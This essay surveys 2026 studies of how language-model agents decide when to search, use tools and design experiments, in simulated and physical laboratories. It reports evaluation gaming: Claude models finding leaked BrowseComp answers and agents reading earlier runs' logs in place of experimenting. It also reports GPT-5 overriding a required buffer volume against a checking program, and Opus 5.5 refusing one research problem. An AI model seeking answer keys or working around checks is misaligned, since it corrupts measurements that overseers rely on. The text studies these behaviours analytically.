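An assistant with a search engine can err by searching when it gains nothing or by answering from memory when a search would have helped. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured both mistakes. They asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other subjects that had come up in real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered once without searching and once after a required search, and then decided for itself whether to search. Below are the factual accuracy scores for four of the models and the share of questions on which each searched.

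| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score by 0.13. Llama always searched, even on questions where this made its answers worse. GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the subjects and scored no better than it did without searching.

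Searching can make a model's answers worse, as it sometimes did for GPT-OSS-120B. Without searching, the model gave inadequate answers to 350 of the 500 questions, and searching improved 44 per cent of these. It answered the other 150 well, but searching made 32 per cent of those answers worse. Search results can be irrelevant or wrong, and a model may rely on them even when what it remembers is correct.

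The hindsight column sets an unfairly high standard, because it picks the better of two answers after both have been scored. Suppose a model is right 85 per cent of the time with or without a search, and its two attempts are independent. At least one attempt will then be right 98 per cent of the time, even though searching adds nothing. Part of GPT-5.5's apparent shortfall of 0.09 could be this kind of luck. Such luck can't explain Mistral's failure to search, since Mistral would have done better by always searching.

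Whether a model overuses or underuses a tool can depend on the subject. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), Qwen3-8B used a calculator needlessly on 38.2 per cent of arithmetic questions. On factual questions, it failed to search when it needed to (17.9 per cent) more often than it searched needlessly (13.2 per cent). On arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B more often failed to use a calculator when it needed one, which happened on 30.1 per cent of all the arithmetic questions.

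*Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model searched less than a large one, even though it holds less knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B searched 1.72 times per question, while Qwen3-32B, which is about twenty times larger, searched 3.02 times. The small model often made up an answer or got the format of the search command wrong. It scored 70.6 on one set of questions when trained always to search, compared with 53.2 when trained to imitate the larger model's behaviour. Its confidence was also a poor guide to when it could skip searching. Letting it answer from memory on the 5 per cent of queries where it was most confident lowered its score by at least 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the large model.

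*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that searching makes models more accurate on questions that have an answer but less likely to flag questions that have none. Models flagged more of these questions when the search results included evidence that there was no answer. For example, an oracle asked who won a prize that was never awarded may find a lot about similar prizes and answer with a name.

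A model's internal activity often already contains the information needed to make a better choice about whether to search. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on this activity to predict which questions a model would get wrong without help. For most of the open models, the classifier was more accurate than asking the model itself. Using it to decide when GPT-OSS-120B should search raised the score from 0.72 to 0.76. Predicting whether a search would improve the answer was much harder, because that also depends on what the search returns. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a similar method cut tool use by 38 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 per cent.

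### When the search turns up the test's answers

A model searching the web can also find the answer to a test question somewhere the test's designers never meant it to look. BrowseComp tests models on questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic revised its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check flagged "unintended solutions". With several copies of the model working together, the check flagged 11. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. With a single copy, the check flagged three more cases than an earlier check had, and Anthropic marked those three wrong.

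Anthropic made the same kind of correction for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The check again flagged 11 cases for the group of copies, five of which were still correct without the leaks, and nine additional cases for the single copy. Judging by how much the scores changed, 11 answers are slightly less than 1 per cent of the test, and no correction lowered a score by a full percentage point.

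A leaked answer helps an oracle scored only on its answers as much as a perfect gauge would. Finding one differs from tampering with the meter that supplies the score, because the answer is true and the score is correct. But it undermines the purpose of BrowseComp, which is to measure how well a model can research a question. That ability matters because a user's next question will have no answer key. The eight answers that Opus 4.6 found again suggest that it often didn't need the leak.

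The counts don't show whether the models were looking for the test's answers or came across them during an ordinary search. The difference matters for safety because a model that reads a leaked page by chance has only searched widely, while one that recognises a test and looks for its answer key is looking for a way to score well.

### Calculation or habit

A model may search because it expects the evidence to improve its answer, as decision theory suggests. Another explanation is that it has learned a habit. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and successful attempts often include searches, so the model keeps searching in similar situations whether or not it helps. Both explanations fit a model that finds a leaked answer, but they differ on whether the model would keep searching when it is no longer useful.

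In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a source that kept returning nothing useful. When asked, the agents called its results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but most still rarely stopped querying because of that judgement. Permission to answer from memory sometimes made them stop early, but regardless of the evidence. Putting a stopping rule or a price per query in the prompt only partly worked.

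Zhang and colleagues also tried having the surrounding program require an answer after five useless results in a row, and every model then answered more questions correctly. Continuing to search would be reasonable if extra queries did no harm and the source might recover, but here they had reduced the number of correct answers. An operator who wants an oracle to stop searching at some point should therefore build the limit into the software rather than rely on an instruction.

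There is also some evidence that a habit of using tools could come from training. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models used tools about 0.93 times on average even for easy school arithmetic, and hardly more for harder problems. Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers used tools considerably more than the open models in the comparison, by 65 per cent in one example. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the training caused the difference, but we would expect this result if developers reward correct answers and don't penalise searches.

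The evidence that assistants calculate what is worth finding out is strongest in simple, well-defined settings. GPT-5's questions in Battleship were close to those an explicit calculation would give, and GPT-6.1 Sol learned useful facts more often than decoys on the smaller planning tasks.

The two explanations may also overlap. Rewarding correct answers reinforces the searches that lead to them, so a learned habit could look much like a calculation in familiar situations and go wrong in unfamiliar ones. That would fit the small model that learned to ask excellent questions about circuits but could not apply the skill to a new kind of task. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, penalise only one of them for each search, and compare how they behave when a source fails in a way neither has seen.

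## Agents that design experiments in simulated laboratories

An assistant that searches the web looks for evidence that somebody has already recorded. An agent that can run experiments can also produce new evidence, so it has to decide which experiments to run as well as where to look. Researchers have begun to test language models on this in simulated laboratories, where a program calculates the result of each experiment. The researchers know the correct answer exactly, so they can check whether the agent's conclusions were right and whether its experiments helped.

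### Albert's five invented worlds

In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe Albert, a system of language-model agents they built at the British research funding agency ARIA. To test whether a model could discover rules it had never read about, they invented five worlds, loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules, which make experiments turn out quite differently from the same experiments on Earth. The rules are secret, to keep them out of later models' training data.

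Each world has between three and six instruments. Some only act on the world, some only measure it, and some do both. Albert divides the work into five roles:

- The Explorer uses the instruments once, at the start, to gather baseline observations.
- The Theorist reads the records and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with experiments to test them.
- The Director chooses which hypothesis to test next.
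- The Technician carries out the experiment and has instructions not to invent a plan of its own.
- The Chronicler condenses old records when they become too long for the model to read.

The Director, a language model, repeats the cycle of theory, choice and experiment until it decides that its theory is complete and submits it. If it is still working after 24 hours, it has to submit its best theory so far. Experiments in these worlds carry no penalty, so a Director that stops early with rules still missing does so out of overconfidence rather than to limit the number of experiments.

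ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (5 June 2026) gives the results for the two newest models it tested. Each result is the best of three runs.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | All five rules | Two of five |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most three of five in each | At most three of five in each |

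In the last three worlds, there were some rules that no model found. Scores had risen considerably in the previous six months, so newer models may do better.

Taking the best of three runs makes a model look more reliable than it is. A model with a 40 per cent chance of solving a world in one run has a 78 per cent chance of solving it at least once in three. The scoring also ignores false rules. As Rowstron and Chadha point out, a model that finds three rules and makes up two more gets the same score as one that finds only the three. An oracle scored this way should submit every rule it can think of, because wrong guesses don't lower its score.

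The number of rules a model finds is only indirect evidence of how well it chooses experiments. A model could choose good experiments and misread the results, or choose poor ones and eventually find the rules because it had 24 hours.

### Reading the old logs

In early runs, the agents could sometimes see logs or working directories from previous attempts. Some tried to read these instead of running new experiments to rediscover the rules. Rowstron and Chadha write that they "do not interpret log-seeking as moral cheating". They see old logs as useful evidence, which a capable agent with a problem to solve will look for.

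This is a fair reading. The logs recorded real observations of the worlds the agents were studying, and a human scientist would normally read a predecessor's notebook before repeating the work. ARIA also calls the environment "underspecified", so the agents weren't ignoring a clear prohibition. Decision theory predicts this behaviour from an agent that wants evidence and can get it with less effort from a file than from an experiment, but an agent that habitually opened every file it could see would do the same.

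The logs still spoiled the test, because one run could benefit from another's discoveries. Rowstron and Chadha responded by isolating the runs and restricting their memory. They concluded that designers should assume agents will look for shortcuts. An operator who doesn't want an oracle to use some source of evidence should therefore make that source inaccessible to it.

### An alloy with a price on each experiment

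In a second task, Albert has to design a material from 40 ingredients. Each experiment tests one mixture and returns noisy estimates of its conductivity, hardness, thermal stability and resistance to corrosion. The best possible material is worth 100 points. The first 15 experiments carry no penalty, and each one after that reduces the score by a fixed amount.

The noise matters because the final score depends on the material's true quality. Suppose an agent tests 100 mixtures that all have a true quality of 70, and the readings have a standard deviation of 5. The highest reading will be about 82.5 on average. Testing that mixture again would probably give a reading closer to 70, so repeating a test can be more useful than testing a new mixture.

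Rowstron and Chadha ran each model 50 times in each of several versions of the task. When the models could write their own programs, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. GPT-5.4 averaged 22.5 experiments when it also had a memory of general strategies from earlier runs. The GPT models typically used the free experiments, kept a record, and then tried small changes to the best mixture so far. The Gemini models more often wrote large optimization programs, which sometimes found excellent materials but frequently ran out of time or computing resources.

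Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average in the version with programs. Whether its extra experiments were worthwhile depends on how many points are deducted for each one. If each deducted 0.1 points, Gemini's 124 additional experiments would have to improve the material by 12.4 points to offset the deduction. At 0.01 points each, an improvement of 1.24 points would be enough. Rowstron and Chadha describe the models as having different search policies, either of which can suit a particular task. Neither programs nor memory reliably improved the scores.

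### Chosen experiments against random ones

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent chooses informative experiments by replacing its choices with random ones. The tests take place in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. Some contain invisible particles or an extra dimension, and in others the forces change over time. The agent places test particles, sets their speeds and charges, and chooses when to measure them. After a fixed number of rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts how particles will move.

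To pass a world, an agent must produce a program with an error below 10 per cent on new particles and an explanation that another language model, using an expert's marking guide, scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and 50 per cent at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22 per cent and 36 per cent, respectively.

Both models did better with experiments they chose themselves than with randomly placed particles. Open models did about equally well either way, so their choices added little. The best open model, Qwen3.5, passed only 9 per cent of the worlds in five attempts.

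Of the two leading models, Opus 4.7 kept improving as Wiemann and colleagues raised the limit from 2 rounds to 16. GPT-5.5 was ahead at first, but after four rounds its explanations and pass rate hardly improved, even as its predictions became more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues think that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in it. An oracle scored only on predictive accuracy would have reason to do the same, as long as the questions resembled the data it already had.

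When the models failed, it was mainly because they experimented too little. In one world the force varied with time, and an agent missed this because it didn't measure at enough different moments. Wiemann and colleagues also cite an analysis of agents' reasoning in eight scientific fields, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 per cent.

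The agents coped better with noisy measurements, at least in some worlds. In a world with 26 particles, Opus 4.7 recognised the noise, designed experiments to reduce its effect, and still explained the physics well when the noise was ten times its usual level. But both leading models' explanations became much worse in a two-particle world once the noise passed 20 per cent.

### A simulator that leaves something out

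Random noise is easier to deal with than an instrument that is consistently wrong. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested this with a standard laboratory problem. An agent has to estimate how well a plate conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how quickly it loses heat to the air. The agent receives the results of one heating experiment and can design four more, choosing the heater's power, how long it runs and where the thermometers go. It also receives a simulator, and estimates the properties by finding the values that make the simulator match the measurements.

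The simulator may be faulty. In some tasks it calculates too coarsely, which the agent can fix by changing the settings. In others it leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate or a conductivity that changes with temperature. In one such case, the best fit looked nearly perfect but underestimated the conductivity by 12 per cent.

For each property, the agent states a range that it is 95 per cent sure contains the true value. The score, for which lower is better, is

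width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth,

with both measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a proper score. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025. The vague range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, while a range of 0.80 to 1.75, which is narrower but misses the truth, scores 2.66. Unlike Albert's scoring, this penalises false confidence heavily.

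Current models usually noticed and corrected a coarse calculation, but they found it much harder to do the same when the simulator left out some of the physics. The table shows the results for three models, at their default settings, when physics was missing.

| Model | Ranges containing the truth | Named the missing physics | Ran a gentle heating experiment | Based the answer on one set of data |
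|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% | 39% |

Fable and Astra looked for conditions in which the simulator was accurate. Gentle heating hardly changes the plate's temperature, so even a conductivity that varies with temperature stays almost constant. A short experiment ends before much heat escapes through the sides. With thermometers inside the plate, the agents could locate a joint and measure the material on either side. They could then discard the data that didn't fit the simulator.

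In one task where the true conductivity at room temperature was 0.70, Opus heated the plate hard in every experiment and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. It had collected enough evidence for a good answer but used it badly. Plotting its estimates against the amount of heating and extending the line to zero would have given 0.71. Astra added experiments with gentler heating and reported 0.70.

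Even when Opus named the missing physics, only 77 per cent of its ranges contained the truth. Astra's ranges did so 82 per cent of the time when it failed to name the missing physics, because its experiments avoided the problem.

Astra always used all four experiments, and Fable did so in 96 per cent of its runs. Most of the other models stopped early, although they got no reward for leaving experiments unused. Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that free experiments will help an agent that mixes good data with data its simulator can't explain. Weston and colleagues haven't tested whether the weaker models would do better if they had to use all four experiments.

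Telling the Claude 5.5 models that the simulator might be wrong and that they should widen their ranges made no difference. Telling them to find conditions where the simulator was accurate improved their scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but their ranges narrowed as their estimates improved, so they contained the truth barely more often. Having the models reason more helped much more. At its second-highest reasoning setting, Opus wrote about 13 times as much text, and its ranges contained the truth 97 per cent of the time. Even at the highest setting, it ran gentle experiments in only 18 per cent of cases. It did well mainly by choosing which of its data to trust.

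Each agent also had to predict the result of a more powerful heating experiment that it wasn't allowed to run. Astra and the current Claude models gave a range that contained the result every time, even when they had the plate's properties wrong. If a company scored an oracle only on such predictions, the oracle would have little reason to discover that its simulator was faulty. It would have more reason when somebody asked about a plate of a different shape, or needed the conductivity for another calculation.

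### Measuring skill in computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model. It is designed to measure skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results separately from skill at programming. The person or model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. Another model, called the Coder, writes and runs the program and reports what happened. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 for every Researcher. Each attempt can use 40 hours of one graphics processor, within a total limit of 120 hours.

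The researchers recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each problem without AI advice, and kept the best attempt. They then compared how much computing each Researcher needed to reach the same score. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score that the expert finished with after 40, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 instead of the experts, then converted the result to the human scale.

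Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier is a geometric mean over problems, so a model that was four times as efficient as the expert on one problem and equally efficient on another would score 2. Multipliers often varied widely between problems, so Opus 5.5 may not have beaten the expert on every one. It also refused one of the eight problems, and when the researchers scored everyone on the other seven, its multiplier was 2.25.

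The result is still impressive, particularly since an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have risen more slowly, doubling about every 15 months, so the models have mostly become better at reaching a good result with little computation.

The experts remained better at judging whether a result was real. The best of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

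These problems provide a reliable score after each experiment, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four problems and told the models only that a hidden score existed. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Claude Opus 5.0 often assembled them from public data chosen to resemble the hidden data. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and these tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. Without the score, both models' multipliers roughly halved, though with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. This resembles an oracle building its own instrument because nobody has supplied one, although the instrument here was only a file of test questions.

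Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the last score and the best forecast that random variation allows. Better forecasts save computation because nobody needs to run an experiment whose result is already clear.

### Letting a program choose the experiment

None of these comparisons shows how close an agent came to the best experiment available. To find that out, someone has to list the plausible hypotheses and calculate what each predicts. Suppose a chemist has two possible laws for the speed of a reaction at concentration C. One is 10C/(1 + C), which levels off, and the other is 5C, which keeps rising. At a concentration of 1, both predict a speed of 5, so a measurement there can't distinguish them. At a concentration of 9, they predict 9 and 45. If the laws are equally likely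 and the instrument is accurate enough, a measurement at 9 has an expected information gain of one bit, compared with zero at 1.

With many hypotheses and noisy instruments, the calculation takes a lot of computing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses an approximation as a reference for language models that plan chemical experiments. A program simulates each possible experiment under each reaction mechanism and checks how well the results would distinguish the mechanisms. To save time, it doesn't readjust the mechanisms to fit the simulated results, so the experiment it chooses may not be exactly the best one.

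*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compares the two approaches on biological data. In one, the model picks an experiment directly. In the other, it states its beliefs and a program uses them to find the experiment with the greatest expected information gain. The program's choices yielded about 2.5 times as much information as those of the best model that picked directly. They also needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer experiments than random selection to reach a given level of belief, but only slightly fewer than Claude Opus 5 choosing directly.

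*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work in a similar way. Language models propose several possible laws, and the system selects an experiment where their predictions disagree most. It then fits the laws to the new result, tests how stable the best one is, and starts again. Once one law is well supported, the system switches to experiments that pin down its details.

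Kabra and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. The table shows how often three methods recovered the correct form of a law in simulated enzyme reactions.

| Method | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian experimental design | 78% | 0% | 32% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 56% | 43% | 35% |

Bayesian experimental design calculates which experiment should reduce uncertainty most. It did best on the easy tasks, where the reactions followed standard laws, and failed on the hard ones, where the laws were nonstandard. Kabra and colleagues attribute this to its limited set of candidate laws. The language model helped mainly by proposing laws that weren't on the standard list.

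On these reactions and two other sets of problems, the strongest rival methods needed roughly two to five times as many experiments to match LLM-AutoSciLab. The comparison with the language model alone exaggerates the benefit of choosing experiments well, because LLM-AutoSciLab also has much better tools for fitting equations. Stronger evidence for that benefit is that recovery dropped substantially on all three sets when Kabra and colleagues removed only the part that chose experiments by disagreement.

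*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) gives the language model an even smaller role, which is to propose possible models of the system under study. Ordinary numerical programs do everything else, including weighing the models, choosing the experiments and making the final predictions. Murphy tested this on enzyme reactions, virtual diabetes patients and simulated nerve cells. In the diabetes test, the agent began with two records for each patient and could choose four more experiments from 48 combinations of meals and insulin doses. It then predicted the effects of meals and doses it had not tried. With the same number of experiments, the agent predicted more accurately in all three tests than a language model that chose the experiments itself.

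The agent's choice of better experiments only partly explains its better predictions. In the nerve-cell test, Murphy also gave a language model the results the agent had collected, and the agent still predicted more accurately. The weaker models playing Battleship also made poor use of good evidence. An oracle may therefore gain little from a program that picks excellent experiments unless another program helps interpret the results.

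A model can also learn to choose informative questions itself, without a separate program to calculate their value. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, rewarded a model for how much information its questions gained in games of Twenty Questions. The trained model asked better questions, needed much less computing than methods that calculate the best question each time, and improved at questioning simulated patients. But people can inspect a separate program's list of hypotheses and its estimate for each experiment, as they could with Scientist AI's experiment generator, whereas with a model trained this way they have only its stated reasons.

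A separate program can still choose experiments badly if its list of hypotheses leaves out the true one. In the heat-conduction task, the thermometers' noise stays the same however hot the plate gets. Doubling the heater's power doubles the rise in temperature, so according to the simulator the measurement will be twice as precise. A program that relied on the simulator would therefore heat the plate hard, which is when some of the missing physics matters most. It could calculate the benefit of gentle heating only if its hypotheses included a plate whose conductivity changed with temperature.

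Murphy's agent has a partial remedy. When even its best model fits the data badly, it prompts the language model for new ones. In one enzyme reaction this happened twice, and a law proposed the second time sharply reduced the error. In another reaction, the agent had settled after 15 experiments on a law that levels off, while the true law keeps rising. The error was more than twice the limit for a pass.

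## Language models connected to physical laboratories

Unlike simulations, physical experiments use up materials, occupy laboratory equipment and sometimes put people at risk, so somebody has to decide which ones to allow. Two well-documented projects show how this has worked with language models. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed tens of thousands of chemical mixtures for robots to test. In the other, a system called Robin proposed experiments on an eye disease, and people carried them out.

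People wanted a cheaper recipe from GPT-5 and a drug candidate from Robin, so neither system is strictly an oracle. But both needed evidence to do their work, and the published reports describe what each system proposed and what people had to provide.

### GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. It uses a mixture of DNA that encodes the protein, lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and many smaller ingredients, such as salts, sugars and amino acids. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 look for the mixture that makes a glowing test protein at the lowest cost per gram.

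Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-5 designed plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures, with four wells for each, and the other wells held controls and standards.
2. A program checked each design against a list of reagents, permitted volumes and other rules, and rejected designs that broke them.
3. Robots filled the wells, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed.
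4. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next plates.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Improved some stock solutions |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Asked GPT-5 to rank the new reagents it had suggested |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding those reagents to the list |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Provided the internet, a computer, a key paper and fuller data; improved the DNA and lysate |
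| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Graded GPT-5's reasoning against an expert's checklist |

The mixture counts in the table add up to 28,008, although the report gives 29,527 for these 480 plates. The whole project took six months and used more than 580 plates to test 36,000 mixtures.

The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre. Not all of the saving came from GPT-5's choices. By the report's figures, a litre of the new mixture cost about $1,283, compared with $1,676 for the old one. Roughly five-sixths of that difference came from using less lysate and DNA, in amounts fixed by Ginkgo's standard protocol, which people wrote. Staff had also improved the lysate and the DNA, so it is unclear how much of the extra protein was due to GPT-5.

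The record also depends on experiments that people did by hand. Reactions in the tiny wells get little oxygen, so staff retested promising mixtures in 2-millilitre tubes. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but 0.29 in the wells. Another mixture made as much in tubes but 0.72 in the wells, so anyone who had only the robots' results would have ranked it far above the cheapest one.

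### What GPT-5 asked for

GPT-5 could use only the reagents on Ginkgo's list. In many of its notebook entries from round 1, it suggested other reagents that might lower the cost. It made so many suggestions that the staff asked it to rank them. They then bought the ones that were commercially available and added them to the list. GPT-5 had also suggested various enzymes, but most could not be bought.

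Many of the suggestions were sensible. GPT-5 identified the ready-to-use building blocks of RNA as the source of much of the cost, and proposed cheaper precursors and ways of recycling them. All six of the best mixtures in the report contain some of these precursors, along with potassium phosphate, which GPT-5 also suggested. It made these suggestions before it was given the paper on the previous record, which used the same ingredients. Its lower-ranked suggestions were less well chosen. Number 18, for example, was a protein that would help only if the laboratory switched to a different form of DNA.

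GPT-5 used the new reagents sparingly in round 2 and more often from round 3. By then it had read the paper, so the increase may not have come from its own earlier reasoning.

GPT-5 also flagged problems with the measurements. In early plates, the standard deviation among wells with the same mixture was more than 40 per cent of their average. Staff diluted some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical figure then fell to 17 per cent, which reduces the error in an average of four wells from about 20 per cent to 8.5 per cent. Getting the same precision from the old solutions would have taken 22 wells per mixture, so each plate could have tested only 14 mixtures instead of 78.

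This complaint resembles the reservoir oracle's request for a gauge more closely than the suggestions about reagents do. Steadier measurements help mainly by allowing better choices, whereas a new reagent goes into the product and can lower the cost directly, much as releasing water prevents an overflow. GPT-5's longest list of requests is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem about a system that seeks only accuracy.

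People decided when to give GPT-5 the internet and the computer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises that GPT-5 set its record within three rounds, or two months, of being given these tools and the paper. But the better lysate and DNA arrived at the same time, so the results don't show how much the tools contributed.

The checking program let through two badly flawed plates out of 480. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override the required volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, which overfilled the wells. Staff added a rule to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in each well, and the plate produced no protein.

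### Robin and a treatment for eye disease

FutureHouse, a research organisation, built Robin, a system that combines language-model agents for searching the literature with another agent, Finch, for analysing data. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin proposed ten possible mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. Its top-ranked test measures how well certain cells behind the retina swallow debris, which they do less well in people with the disease.

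Robin then proposed 30 drugs and ranked them, and people tested the top five. The work went back and forth between them:

- Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensitive retinal cells. The researchers used fluorescent beads instead, because these were available.
- One of the five, a compound called Y-27632, made the cells swallow more beads. Robin suggested RNA sequencing to find out which genes became more active in treated cells, and people did the experiment. Finch found that the activity of a gene involved in removing fats had tripled.
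- Robin also proposed a second set of drugs, and people tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, so the first round was enough to suggest it. The RNA sequencing helped explain how Y-27632 might work, but it would have been worth little if the only goal had been to pick the next drug. The sequencing also lacked a useful comparison, and Ghareeb and colleagues say more work is needed to find out whether the gene changes are specific to Y-27632 or would follow any large increase in swallowing.

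Finch calculated that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Both results favour the drug, but the difference would matter a great deal to a researcher deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial.

*Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026. In an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), FutureHouse says the published version includes tests on cells taken directly from human retinas. It also describes a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm and has never been given to a person.

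Robin outlines experiments, but people still have to write the detailed instructions. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the *Nature* paper calls for stronger links to automated laboratories.

### Who wanted the experiments?

A demand for an experiment can come from the goal people set, from a choice they left to the model, or from a request the model generates for something nobody offered.

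| | GPT-5 | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Goal set by people | Cheaper protein, with a target number of plates | A treatment for a named disease |
| Choices people left to the system | Mixtures of listed reagents | A test, drugs and follow-up experiments |
| Requests for anything else | Unlisted reagents | None described |

People set the target number of plates, which accounts for most of the 36,000 mixtures, so the total isn't evidence that GPT-5 wanted to run experiments. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about Robin and other systems, for which people still specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success.

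Robin's proposal to run RNA sequencing was less spontaneous than it looks, because its designers had given it the ability to propose follow-up tests. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that Robin almost always called its tools in the same order, so they rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps. A program with a step for proposing an experiment will propose one whether or not it predicts a useful result.

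There is little evidence of unprompted requests. The best example is a published notebook entry with a section of GPT-5's ideas for future reagents, but GPT-5 may have included these because of how people had asked it to write the notebook, rather than on its own initiative. The ideas are also only for ingredients. Neither project's report describes the system asking, uninvited, for a new instrument or for more experiments than people had planned. This is weak evidence that such requests are rare, because a report on a successful project could easily leave out suggestions that the staff ignored.

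A better test would record every request along with the instructions that preceded it. Researchers could run the same project with and without an invitation to suggest improvements. In some runs, they could also tell the model that new supplies would arrive only after the last round. The requests should then stop if the model makes them for their expected benefit, but would probably continue if it has learned to end its reports with a list of ideas.

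### What a search of existing data left open

Anthropic's September 2026 search for enzymes shows how much an AI system can do before it needs a laboratory. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 agent sessions. The agents examined about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent people 19 reports.

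An agent made the discovery while following a tangent, when it noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes, but lacks the genes that normally accompany it. Credit for the discovery is disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen expert said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work.

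Anthropic's scientists then found in laboratory tests that cells copy the repeats into a set of short RNAs. They had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. On 7 October, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the system's function as unknown.

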